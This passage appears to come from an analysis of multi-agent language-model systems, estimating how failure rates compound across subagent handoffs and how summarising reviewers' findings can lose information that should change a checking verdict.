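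The estimate of m uses Cemri and colleagues' collection. If each brief independently goes wrong 6.1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of handoffs. With 14 handoffs, the median for the ChatDev framework, that chance is 1 − 0.939¹⁴, or 59%, and ChatDev's actual failure rate was 62.1%. But most of the evidence that failures rise with handoffs in this way comes from one other framework, Magentic. Runs that go wrong may also produce more handoffs as the agents try to recover, which would make briefs look less reliable than they are. Treating a misunderstood brief as a total loss may also overstate the harm, since the subagent may still return something useful.

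He acknowledges that the measure of a clean context is too strict, because any wrong item counts as total failure. A long report can often still be useful with one wrong fact in it. When He added this measure to the cost calculation, using the 4.6% rate at which tools return errors, the model predicted that nearly every session should use subagents. A graded measure, in which more errors do more damage, would weaken the case for extra tiers.

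### Findings and verdicts

He's count of findings is mainly about getting work done, but it also applies to checking when the findings are problems that reviewers have noticed. If ten reviewers each read part of a safety report and summarise their concerns, an orchestrator that condenses the summaries again may drop the one concern that should have changed the verdict. The clean-context calculation applies more directly to checking, since a false statement in the integrator's context can lead to a wrong verdict even if every reviewer did good work.

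The model doesn't cover cases where several checkers examine the same claim. It assumes that each subagent has different material, so if one loses a finding, no other can supply it.

Not every handoff needs a summary, either. He shows that a hierarchy could avoid most of its losses if each agent passed on essentially everything up to a certain number of items. Language models may not manage this with long reports, but an ordinary program can copy a fixed set of fields from each checker into a table without losing any. The integrator would still miss any information that had no field, such as the footnote about the correction to the third drug trial.
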